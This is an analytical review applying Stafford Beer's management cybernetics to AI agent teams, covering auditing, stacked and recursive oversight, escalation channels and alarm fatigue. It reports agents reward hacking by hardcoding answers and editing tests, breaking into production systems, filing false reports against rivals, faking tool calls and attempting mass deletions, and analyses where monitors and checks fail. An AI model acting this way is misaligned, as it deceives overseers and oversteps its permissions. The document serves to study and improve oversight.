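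Giving agents a means of coordination does not ensure that they use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than of coding skill. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found something similar in simulated office work with ten models. An agent with access to personnel and other restricted records could ask what the person behind a request was allowed to see. It never did in 90 runs, and restricted information reached someone without permission in 70 of them. When the researchers changed the workflow to attach the requester's permissions to each request automatically, there were no leaks in 20 runs with one of the models, and the agents still answered every request.

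Beer's prediction therefore has some support. Agents that share work need a way to avoid clashes, though a clumsy method can cause more problems than it prevents, and automatic methods seem to work better than voluntary ones. But most of this evidence comes from developers' accounts without control groups, and programmers were using version control to avoid clashes long before anyone applied Beer's ideas to agents.

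### How much should the centre do?

Beer wanted the centre to leave units alone unless the whole was at stake. Kim and colleagues compared teams with and without an orchestrator, which doesn't directly test how often an orchestrator should intervene. Teams that debated did better than teams with an orchestrator on web research, office tasks and crafting, but slightly worse on financial analysis and software repair. The diorite wall is a good example of a centre doing too much, and it also breaks the sociotechnical rule of minimum critical specification, but one example can't establish how much intervention is too much.

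Cursor's agents did badly without a centre. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. Cursor then separated planning from execution. In a note on Cursor's post, Willison (2026) explains that planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Organised this way, the agents wrote over a million lines of code. This fits Beer's view that coordination needs internal control above it, and the sub-planners look rather like recursion. The design fits less well with the advice to intervene little, since the planners decide what every worker does next.

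Yet the teams run by Carlini and by Zhan and colleagues made progress without a planner. Zhan and colleagues point out that some of their 1,024 agents took on integrating other agents' work. A follower of Beer could call this a distributed System 3, but could say the same of any team that succeeds. The organisation was also not wholly spontaneous, because the prompt told every agent to claim, verify and merge. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents that learn from collective rewards. They sent private messages mainly through a hub, but also paid close attention to each other's public messages. As these organisations grew, public communication rose faster than the number of agents, while code output rose more slowly.

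Local freedom can fail when the centre does too little. In another workflow built by Ma and colleagues, five service agents could each compensate a customer up to a limit, and the company also capped the total. Payments within the individual limits could together exceed the cap, and the agents broke it in 47 of 60 runs. They could look up earlier payments, but under pressure to perform they did so less often and paid out more. After a repair to the workflow, one model kept within the cap in all 20 runs. Beer would have expected a shared budget to need a System 3, but an accountant would also have expected it to need central control.

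Experiments also give mixed results on where to put the best model. Kim and colleagues found that strong agents under a weak orchestrator did slightly better on web research than weak agents under a strong one, in all three model families. This fits Beer's preference for capable units. But NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that using a more capable model as the manager significantly improved the outcome. That manager reviewed everyone's opinions and made the final decision, so its ability mattered more.

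The prediction that a centre should intervene little remains untested. A test would use the same agents, tasks and amount of computing throughout, and vary only how often the orchestrator may change an agent's assignment or method: never, only after a missed deadline, every hour, or after every step. Beer's advice implies that results should be best when the orchestrator intervenes rarely, but not when it never does. If results kept improving as the orchestrator intervened more, his advice would be wrong for AI agents, though it could still be right for human managers.

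### Looking at the work itself

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, these fall into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The last two are easy to match with Beer's coordination and audit functions, but a list of failures doesn't show that adding a function would prevent them.

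Ma and colleagues built on that work with 13 risks, stating for each what would count as a failure and what evidence would establish it. They also tested some repairs. One of their workflows bears on Beer's complaint about the fixed form of routine reports. A pricing committee had not approved a customer's discount, and this fact had to pass through several records. The first summary of the deal was wrong about the decision in 3 of 146 cases. The entry in the customer database, which had a status field to fill in, was wrong in 43 of 150. In the end, 38 of 150 customers received an email that was wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The database entry came later in the chain than the summary, so the additional handover, as well as the form, may have caused the extra errors.

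An overseer who read only the last email would have no reason to doubt it, so Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent the full record of messages, actions and documents from 100 runs. The workflow was designed to provoke a particular failure, which occurred in 44 of the runs, and the auditor found all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. These are not necessarily false alarms, because the auditor was free to report faults of any kind. Three other models tested as auditors found 44, 41 and only 18 of the failures.

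The auditor had to cite the step in the record that supported each part of its finding. With this rule, 80 of its 81 findings cited real steps. When the same model was simply asked for an audit, only 42 of 87 findings did, though it still spotted 43 of the 44 failures. The rule made the audit much easier for a person to check but barely improved detection.

After repairs guided by the auditor's findings, the original failures appeared in 3 of 100 new runs. This result is not comparable with the earlier 44, because Ma and colleagues had chosen the earlier runs to include many failures.

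Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, compared an auditor that only observes with one that also intervenes. Both versions link each claim about the work to the action and evidence behind it. The intervening version, iCORE-Audit, also sends a diagnosis to the responsible agent and checks the proposed repair before accepting it. Intervention raised the final score from 0.638 to 0.789 in scripted runs and from 0.356 to 0.667 with a language model. The passive observer did worse than the best of the systems that saw only part of the record, so access to more of the record did not help by itself. The language-model result may not carry over to capable agents, because it rests on 18 matched pairs of runs with a tiny model (half a billion parameters) that chose from a fixed set of candidates.

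Neither experiment tests Beer's claim that direct inspection catches what reports miss. Ma and colleagues showed that an auditor with the full record can find faults, but they did not test one that saw only the agents' reports. Zhang and colleagues varied intervention while keeping the view the same. One episode from the 1,024-agent project gives some support to Beer's claim. Several agents withdrew their approval of a contribution after another agent found a concrete case in which it failed. Ma and colleagues could make the missing comparison with little extra work by giving the same auditor only the final reports from their 100 runs and counting how many of the 44 failures it still finds.

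### A universal model and a result that depends on the task

The best arrangement in Kim and colleagues' study depended on the task, which seems awkward for a model that Beer applied to every viable system. Beer could reply that an agent crafting a wall alone can perform all five functions itself, and that three colleagues would only hinder it. This is fair, but it means that a designer can't use the model to choose between one agent and four. Contingency theory, a rival from organisation studies, at least starts from the idea that the right structure depends on the work.

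A channel that helped with some tasks and did harm in others would be a bigger problem for Beer, and the same data may contain one. Adding direct contact between agents to an orchestrated team raised success at crafting from 28.2% to 34.6%, but lowered it in financial analysis from 63.1% to 60.4%. If this contact counts as System 2, then System 2 isn't always useful, let alone necessary. Beer's defenders could reply that the agents were sharing findings rather than preventing clashes, or that a loss of less than three points may be chance.

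The benchmarks also don't test whether an organisation can last, which was Beer's main concern. An attempt takes only a few dozen turns. A team hardly needs an outlook on the future or a policy for that, so its success without them is no evidence that a permanent fleet could do without them too. Cursor's project is more relevant because it ran for weeks, and Cursor reports that its agents still need periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. A missing System 4 might well cause these symptoms, but so might a context full of old messages, which affects single agents as well. To find out which is responsible, Cursor could give some of its fleets an agent that watches for outside changes, restart the agents' contexts more often in others, and compare how long each fleet keeps to its original goal.

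## Does oversight hold when overseers are stacked in levels?

An auditor can be wrong too, and a common remedy is to put another overseer above it. The second overseer helps much less than it seems to when it makes the same mistakes as the auditor, and some ways of connecting the levels make oversight worse.

### Two meanings of "recursive"

Under Beer's principle of recursion, an agent that runs sub-agents needs the same five functions as the fleet it belongs to. Each level has different decisions to make, so the orchestrator does not recheck everything the sub-agents do. The principle does not require one level to be more capable than another.

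Recursive oversight is an idea from AI safety for extending trust to more capable systems. People cannot reliably check a system far more capable than they are, so they use a trusted weak system to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger system and use it to oversee one that is stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this process nested scalable oversight.

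Evidence for having Beer's five functions at every level is not evidence for recursive oversight, or vice versa. If fleets with all five functions at every level released better software, that would support Beer, but it would not show that a weak overseer can catch a strong agent's errors, because all the agents in those fleets might be equally capable. Cursor's success with sub-planners is therefore not evidence that recursive oversight works. Similarly, a chain of overseers could work perfectly without any of them having a coordination function or an outlook on the future, so its success would not support Beer.

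### What extra checks are worth

In the simplest arrangement, several overseers check the same piece of work and any of them can stop it. If there are three overseers, each catches 80% of errors, and their misses are independent, the probability that an error gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to all three checks, though each still catches 80% overall. Out of 100 errors, each check misses the ten invisible ones and ten of the 90 visible ones, or 11.1% of the visible errors. If the checks miss visible errors independently, all three miss a given one with a probability of 0.111³, or 0.14%, which adds about 0.12 errors to the ten invisible ones. The total is 10.1%, more than 12 times the 0.8% that would get through if all misses were independent. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each catches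 80% of errors in both cases.

A fourth check with the same blind spot would lower the figure only from 10.12% to 10.01%, while one that caught just half of all errors but shared no blind spot with the others would lower it to 5.1%.

The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. In the table, each check catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work, and the checks' mistakes are independent of one another.

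| Arrangement | Errors stopped | Sound work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 10% |
| Three checks, any of which can stop the work | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Three checks, two of which must object | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Three levels, each of which can dismiss a warning from the level below | 51.2% | 0.1% |

In the last arrangement, adding levels makes the system worse at catching errors even though every level is competent. Beer's alarm signal would avoid this loss, because the levels in between are not allowed to dismiss it.

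### Why overseers miss the same things

Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

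In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, where different agents made the same mistakes.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure (3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 is about 0.45). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half the gain expected from independent failures.

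Language models also tend to pick the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using a judge from another company is therefore only a partial remedy, and the problem may grow as models improve. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated weaker ones because it accepted the errors they shared. These judges relied only on their own knowledge, and a judge with the source material might do better.

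In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on checks for agents. Its test set contained 560 actions that a check should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the overlap was 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

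Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and a judge paired with the rules was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. Four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers if referring an action to a person counts as a miss, and 1.79 if it counts as a catch.

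Improving one layer can also leave the whole system no better. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But when combined with any three of the judges, the larger rule set stopped exactly the same actions as the old one, because those judges already caught everything the extra rules caught.

The rules had an advantage in this comparison because their developers had tuned them on 300 of the 1,119 test cases and added more rules after seeing where they failed on another 630. On the remaining cases, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get around the checks, and Yang does not claim to have shown that rules and judges fail independently. The result supports combining different kinds of check, provided someone has written rules for the dangers in question.

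### When one overseer knows another's verdict

Overseers with different blind spots can still lose their independence if one sees the other's conclusion first. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this in people. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The participants saw answers from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and knew that it was sometimes wrong. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, which made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, compared with 73% for ten people who worked without AI.

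In another experiment by the same team, some participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They did better on questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

The study did not test a second overseer reviewing a first, and AI overseers may behave differently from people. But a reviewer who reads "approved" before looking at the work is in a similar position to the people in the study. A company could hide the first verdict from half of its second-level reviewers and compare how many planted faults each half finds. If hiding it made no difference, the company could keep showing reviewers the first verdict, which saves them time.

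### Tiers in a medical system

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of AI reviewers arranged in tiers. The system is modelled on a hospital, where a nurse may refer a case to a physician and the physician to a specialist. One component chooses the medical roles a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk, states its confidence and recommends whether to refer the case upwards. The next tier may accept the case or send it back. A final agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision.

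Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, this tiered system scored 62.0% on a set of triage decisions, against 57.1% for the best of ten other methods. A simple majority vote scored 54.1%, barely above the 53.2% of a single model with no special help. On a multiple-choice safety test, it led by only 0.7 points, less than the margin of error.

The researchers then removed one tier at a time. Performance fell most without the first tier and least without the third. They concluded that the first tier is a vital filter, but it contained three agents and the third tier only one, so the number of agents lost could explain much of the difference. The scoring is also unclear, because the paper describes lower scores on the benchmark as safer but ranks its own system first for having the highest. The researchers presumably reversed the scale, as they say they did for another benchmark, since otherwise the results would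 mean that removing a tier made the system safer.

The tiered system also beat, by more than 3.2%, versions that put every agent in the same tier. But a single agent that played all the roles in turn did only slightly worse than the full system. Much of the benefit may therefore come from considering a case from several points of view, which doesn't require separate tiers.

The most useful finding for a designer is that putting the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it worked nearly as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order did worse. This makes sense when higher tiers receive only the cases that lower tiers refer. If the first tier recognises 80% of dangerous cases and clears the rest, even a flawless specialist above it can catch no more than 80%. A company that tries to save money by putting a cheap model at the bottom and an expensive one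 at the top may be paying for ability it rarely uses.

### A chain from weaker to stronger

In recursive oversight, every step must succeed, because an untrustworthy system that passes its test becomes an overseer of the next system. When several checks are stacked on one piece of work, by contrast, a single success can be enough.

Engels and colleagues estimated the odds with Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict results. They had language models play four games, in which an overseer tried to:

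- identify a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia
- pick the right side in a debate
- spot a hidden flaw in a program
- keep an AI contained in a simulated company.

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in 11.

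The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps.

To find the best number of levels, they divided the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system into equal steps. They multiplied together the chances of success at each step, and tried every number of steps from one to 20. The table applies their formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming each point of general ability adds one point to both of a model's ratings. The overseer's advantage is its rating minus the opponent's when the two have equal general ability.

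| Levels of oversight | No advantage | Advantage of 200 points | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 21.0% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 13.1% | 47.9% |

An extra level narrows the gap at every step but adds another game the overseer has to win. If the task gives overseers no advantage, even a second level makes oversight worse. If it gives them an enormous advantage, the best number of levels approaches the total gap multiplied by ln 10/400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

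With the ratings from the actual games and the best number of levels for each, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for flawed code and 9.4% for the simulated company. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate rate is only slightly better than chance. The rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

These figures are calculated for chains that nobody ran. The models played only single steps, and the formula treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors better or worse. For example, two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Similarity between overseers, which weakens a stack of checks, could therefore improve a chain's chance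 of success.

Recchia and colleagues also question the finding that stronger models were better debate judges. The questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers. The models in the study are well behind today's, so its method is more likely to remain useful than its percentages.

### Does Beer's theory give the number of levels?

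Beer's recursion gives no such number. The levels in his model depend on which units contain other units and where the analyst draws the boundaries. A fleet whose agents run sub-agents has the same levels whether its reviewers catch 80% of errors or 20%. In the calculations above, whether oversight holds depends on miss rates, how much the misses overlap, false alarms and gaps in ability. His account of recursion includes none of these.

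His arithmetic of managers' time gives a reason to add a level, since one manager has more reports than he can read. But a designer can't tell from it whether the new level will catch more errors than it misses by dismissing sound warnings.

Ashby's theory comes closer. A second judge with the same information and blind spots can't respond to the faults the first one missed, so it should add little. Yang's results fit this, but the point is also standard in reliability engineering, which has its own measures for failures with a common cause. Neither theory could have predicted that the two judges would miss 5.2% together, because that depends on the judges.

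A designer has to measure the overlap. Suppose the owners of the coding fleet plant 500 faults and their current checks miss 50. A proposed extra check catches 30 of those 50, but also blocks 2% of the sound work that the other checks would have passed. If the fleet makes 300 changes a day, nearly all of them sound, the owners will have to release about six good changes a day by hand. At five minutes each, this takes them half an hour a day. If the extra check had caught only two of the 50, they would probably do better to spend that half hour inspecting the agents' work themselves.

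## Do AI agents use escalation channels, and do the channels help?

One design rule drawn from Beer's algedonic signal is that a serious alarm should go straight to the people in charge, skipping any level that might filter it out. This doesn't help if agents never raise the alarm, or if the person who receives it has stopped reading alarms. Since 2025, researchers have learned a fair amount about both of these problems but almost nothing about skipping levels.

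### Agents that carry on

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) recounts that some of the agents' tasks were impossible as configured, and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. Agents continued for days after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. If they had reported that belief, a person could have corrected it. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes.

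Laboratory results are not much better. Gomez cites a 2026 study in which Luo and colleagues gave 13 models tasks that could not be resolved. Most models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, and stopped promptly even less often.

Agents do ask people for input in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. But 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

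A good test must also detect agents that stop too readily. The benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with close variants in which it should stop. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have measured whether agents stop and whether they overstep their limits, but never both in the same study.

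### A reporting tool and a written policy

Gomez comes close to measuring both whether agents use escalation channels and whether the channels help. In her experiment, each agent had to write a program and keep revising it until it passed a set of tests, but the tests for all nine problems were defective. For example, one problem allowed any pair of numbers with a certain mathematical property, but its test accepted only one stored answer, which included the date of the programming contest, a number no sound method would produce. An agent could still pass by hardcoding (writing the expected output into its program) or by editing the test file, and Gomez counted either as cheating.

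She gave agents a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer, a written policy that prohibited hardcoding and changing the tests, both, or neither. She also tried giving them only a short instruction not to cheat. Under each arrangement, eight models attempted each problem five times, making 360 attempts.

| Arrangement | Cheated | Cheated, leaving out test edits that came with a correct solution | Solved the problem | Sent a report |
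|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | 50.6% | No tool |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% | 50.3% | No tool |
| Tool | 15.0% | 10.6% | 53.6% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 4.7% | 53.1% | No tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 3.6% | 52.5% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy in place, only two of the eight models cheated, both of them Gemini models. Gomez found no significant change in the share of problems solved, though her data don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points. The agents that sent reports did not simply give up. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported more than any other model, sent reports in 24 attempts with both measures in place and also submitted a correct solution in ten of them.

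### How much the tool contributed

The policy evidently accounted for most of the reduction in cheating. With the tool alone, agents sent a report in only about one attempt in six, and two models cheated slightly more than they had without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 11 attempts out of 45 to 13, and GPT-5.6 Luna from seven to eight, which could easily be chance. With both the tool and the policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash never sent a report, yet it cheated less than it had with neither. It may have responded to the policy or to the prompt's description of the tool.

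The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instruction that came with it, because the prompt told agents with the tool that reporting is "always preferable to gaming the tests". The short instruction without any tool did nearly as well as the tool (16.9% against 15.0%). Gomez acknowledges the problem and suggests describing the tool neutrally.

The results also depend on whether editing a test file counts as cheating when the agent's solution is correct. Under the four main arrangements, agents edited a test file in 95 attempts, and in 70 of those they also submitted a correct solution. Excluding these 70, as the table's middle column does, makes the short instruction look better than the tool, and adding the tool to the policy then prevents only four more cases of cheating in 360 attempts. Gomez has good reason to count the edits, though, because an owner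 would usually not have known that the tests had changed. Agents mentioned the edits in only three of the 95 submitted answers.

Two other features of the study limit how far its percentages apply elsewhere. All nine problems came from one benchmark, and the rate of cheating without either measure ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across them. Gomez also dropped six of the 14 models she screened because they cheated in less than 8% of attempts. The screening attempts seem to have also served as the baseline, since the figures are identical. A model that cheated unusually often by chance was therefore more likely to be included, and would probably have cheated less the next time even without either measure.

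The tool is more clearly useful as a source of information. Agents often noticed that something was wrong with the tests but did not mention it in their answers. Across all 1,800 attempts, they raised a concern in their reasoning or code comments in 797, but in their submitted answers in only 213. In the 720 attempts where agents had the tool, a monitor that read their reasoning and comments identified the defect in 275. Adding the agents' reports raised this to 348. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect.

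That accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because every problem given to agents with the tool had a defect to report. Gomez gave the nine problems with sound tests only to agents without the tool, so her experiment can't show how often agents would report a fault that did not exist. People reading the reports would need to know that most.

### A channel with no levels to skip

Gomez took her design from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it. She also compares her tool to whistleblowing, and she cites neither Ashby nor Beer. Her earlier study, from 2025, placed ten models in a scenario where they could use blackmail. An escalation channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%.

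Both results support giving agents somewhere to report a problem, but that is only part of Beer's rule. The coding experiment did not test whether reports get past intermediate levels that could suppress them, because it had only one agent and one notional reviewer. It also did not test the response to a report, because the tool returned an automatic receipt.

To test the rest of the rule, an experimenter could plant serious faults, such as customers' card numbers in a log file, in two sets of coding fleets. In one set, alarms would go to each fleet's orchestrator, which would decide whether to pass them on to the owner. In the other, alarms would go to the orchestrator and the owner at the same time. The experimenter would count how many planted faults each owner hears about within ten minutes and how many false alarms each owner receives. If the orchestrators passed on nearly all the real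 alarms and held back most of the false ones, the advice to bypass orchestrators would be bad for those fleets.

### False reports

Agents can also use an escalation channel against other agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents competing to market products, win chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the reported agent. In some runs, half the agents were models that the researchers had trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice.

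Whether those models reported honestly seems to have depended on what a report could gain them. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as badly behaved ones. In the fishing simulation, they filed mostly accurate reports, perhaps because removing an agent that overfished protected their own catch.

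A small language model that checked each report improved the results in all 12 settings tested. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well in some settings, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because honest agents also make mistakes. The most dependable method gave each agent a reputation score, which in its basic form is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f) for an agent with v valid reports and f false ones. A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for one report to trigger a check. One false report lowers the score to 1/2, so the agent's next report no longer triggers a check by itself. An improved version penalizes each further false report more heavily than the last, and it came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings.

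Reputation conflicts with Beer's rule because it adds another filter. Suppose an agent in the online shop's fleet raises a false alarm and later finds leaked card numbers. Its second warning might wait until another report supports it. A designer could avoid this by using reputation only for complaints about other agents and checking alarms about leaks or deletions automatically, whoever sends them. For example, a program can search a log for card numbers in seconds.

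The coding fleet also has less reason to lie than agents competing for customers, unless the orchestrator gives bigger budgets to agents that outperform their neighbours. But reports can also be forged. Gomez cites an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained deliberately faked tool calls. An alarm channel therefore needs a way to verify who sent a message and whether the events it describes happened.

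### More alarms than anyone can read

Suppose a large fleet of agents takes 10,000 actions an hour and ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each hour it raises nine real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. At three minutes each, one hour's alarms take almost five and a half hours to review, so keeping up would require more than five people working without a break.

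If the company has only one reviewer, that person can check 20 alarms an hour. If the reviewer picks them at random, they will include on average between one and two of the nine real ones. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, but even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would catch only about 17% of all harmful actions.

Raising the catch rate to 99% would hardly help, because it adds less than one real alarm an hour and the reviewer still can't read most of the alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% leaves about 19 alarms an hour, which one person could review in 57 minutes. The reviewer is short of time, not possible responses, so the variety inequality would not reveal the problem.

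Beer recognised that a system can fail at the receiving end. He applied requisite variety to the parts of an organisation, the channels between them, and the points where a message crosses from one part to another. His example was psychiatry, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis did not help doctors manage the illness. A detailed report from an agent is similarly wasted on a reviewer who can only click yes or no. The figures in the alarm example, however, come from ordinary probability, not from Beer's principles.

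Other fields have long had mostly false alarms. The blog rentierdigital cites a finding by Arizona State University's Center for Problem-Oriented Policing that 94% to 98% of burglar alarm activations are false, and says that police respond more slowly and homeowners stop checking as a result. It also mentions burglars who set off an alarm repeatedly before breaking in, so that the owner will ignore it. An attacker who controlled one agent could try this on the fleet's owners. The evidence is second-hand, but the share of false alarms is close to the 92% in the example, which assumed a monitor that sounds quite good.

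### What people approve

Many coding agents ask permission before each command, so their users face a similar stream of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

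Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. That is a small gain for interrupting someone dozens of times, although people might pay more attention if they saw only a few requests that the classifier had already found suspicious.

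Anthropic published these figures to support its own product, and the testers worked in an environment where they would not lose their own files if they made a mistake. The announcement doesn't give the classifier's false alarm rate in the experiment. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

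People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. The gap suggests that they read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure their attention to danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five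 most common reasons listed.

Developers now put an automatic reviewer between the agent and the user. Cursor reports that its reviewer sends the agent an explanation when it blocks an action, and that the agent can often find a safer way to proceed. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Claude Code works in much the same way, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The agent gets a chance to find another approach before a person steps in, much as Cybersyn's planned warnings were to go up a level only if a factory did not recover in time.

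Beer's rule would add an exception for serious cases. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Under a count of three blocks, such an attempt counts the same as any other blocked command. An algedonic signal would alert the owner immediately, even if the agent then found a harmless alternative, and the owner could withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything. If only one blocked action in 1,000 is that serious, the extra alarms would take very little of the owner's time.

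### The legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to halt them safely, with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain biometric systems, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

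These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Agents that maintain an online shop's code would not normally fall into either group.

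Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to match the risks, but it doesn't limit how many alarms one person may face or set a minimum share of dangerous actions that a reviewer must catch. Even if a company gave the lone reviewer in the alarm example a stop button and a course on automation bias, 89 of the 109 alarms each hour would still go unread.

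## How can a working principle be told from a borrowed name?

Most experiments on agent teams have used systems whose builders did not have Beer's model in mind. Since about 2000, a few groups of engineers have deliberately designed software or robots from the model. Their work should be the best evidence of whether it helps, but only one group seems to have measured what happened when a function was missing, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of a system based on Beer's model with a matched system built some other way.

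### Designs and a few working systems

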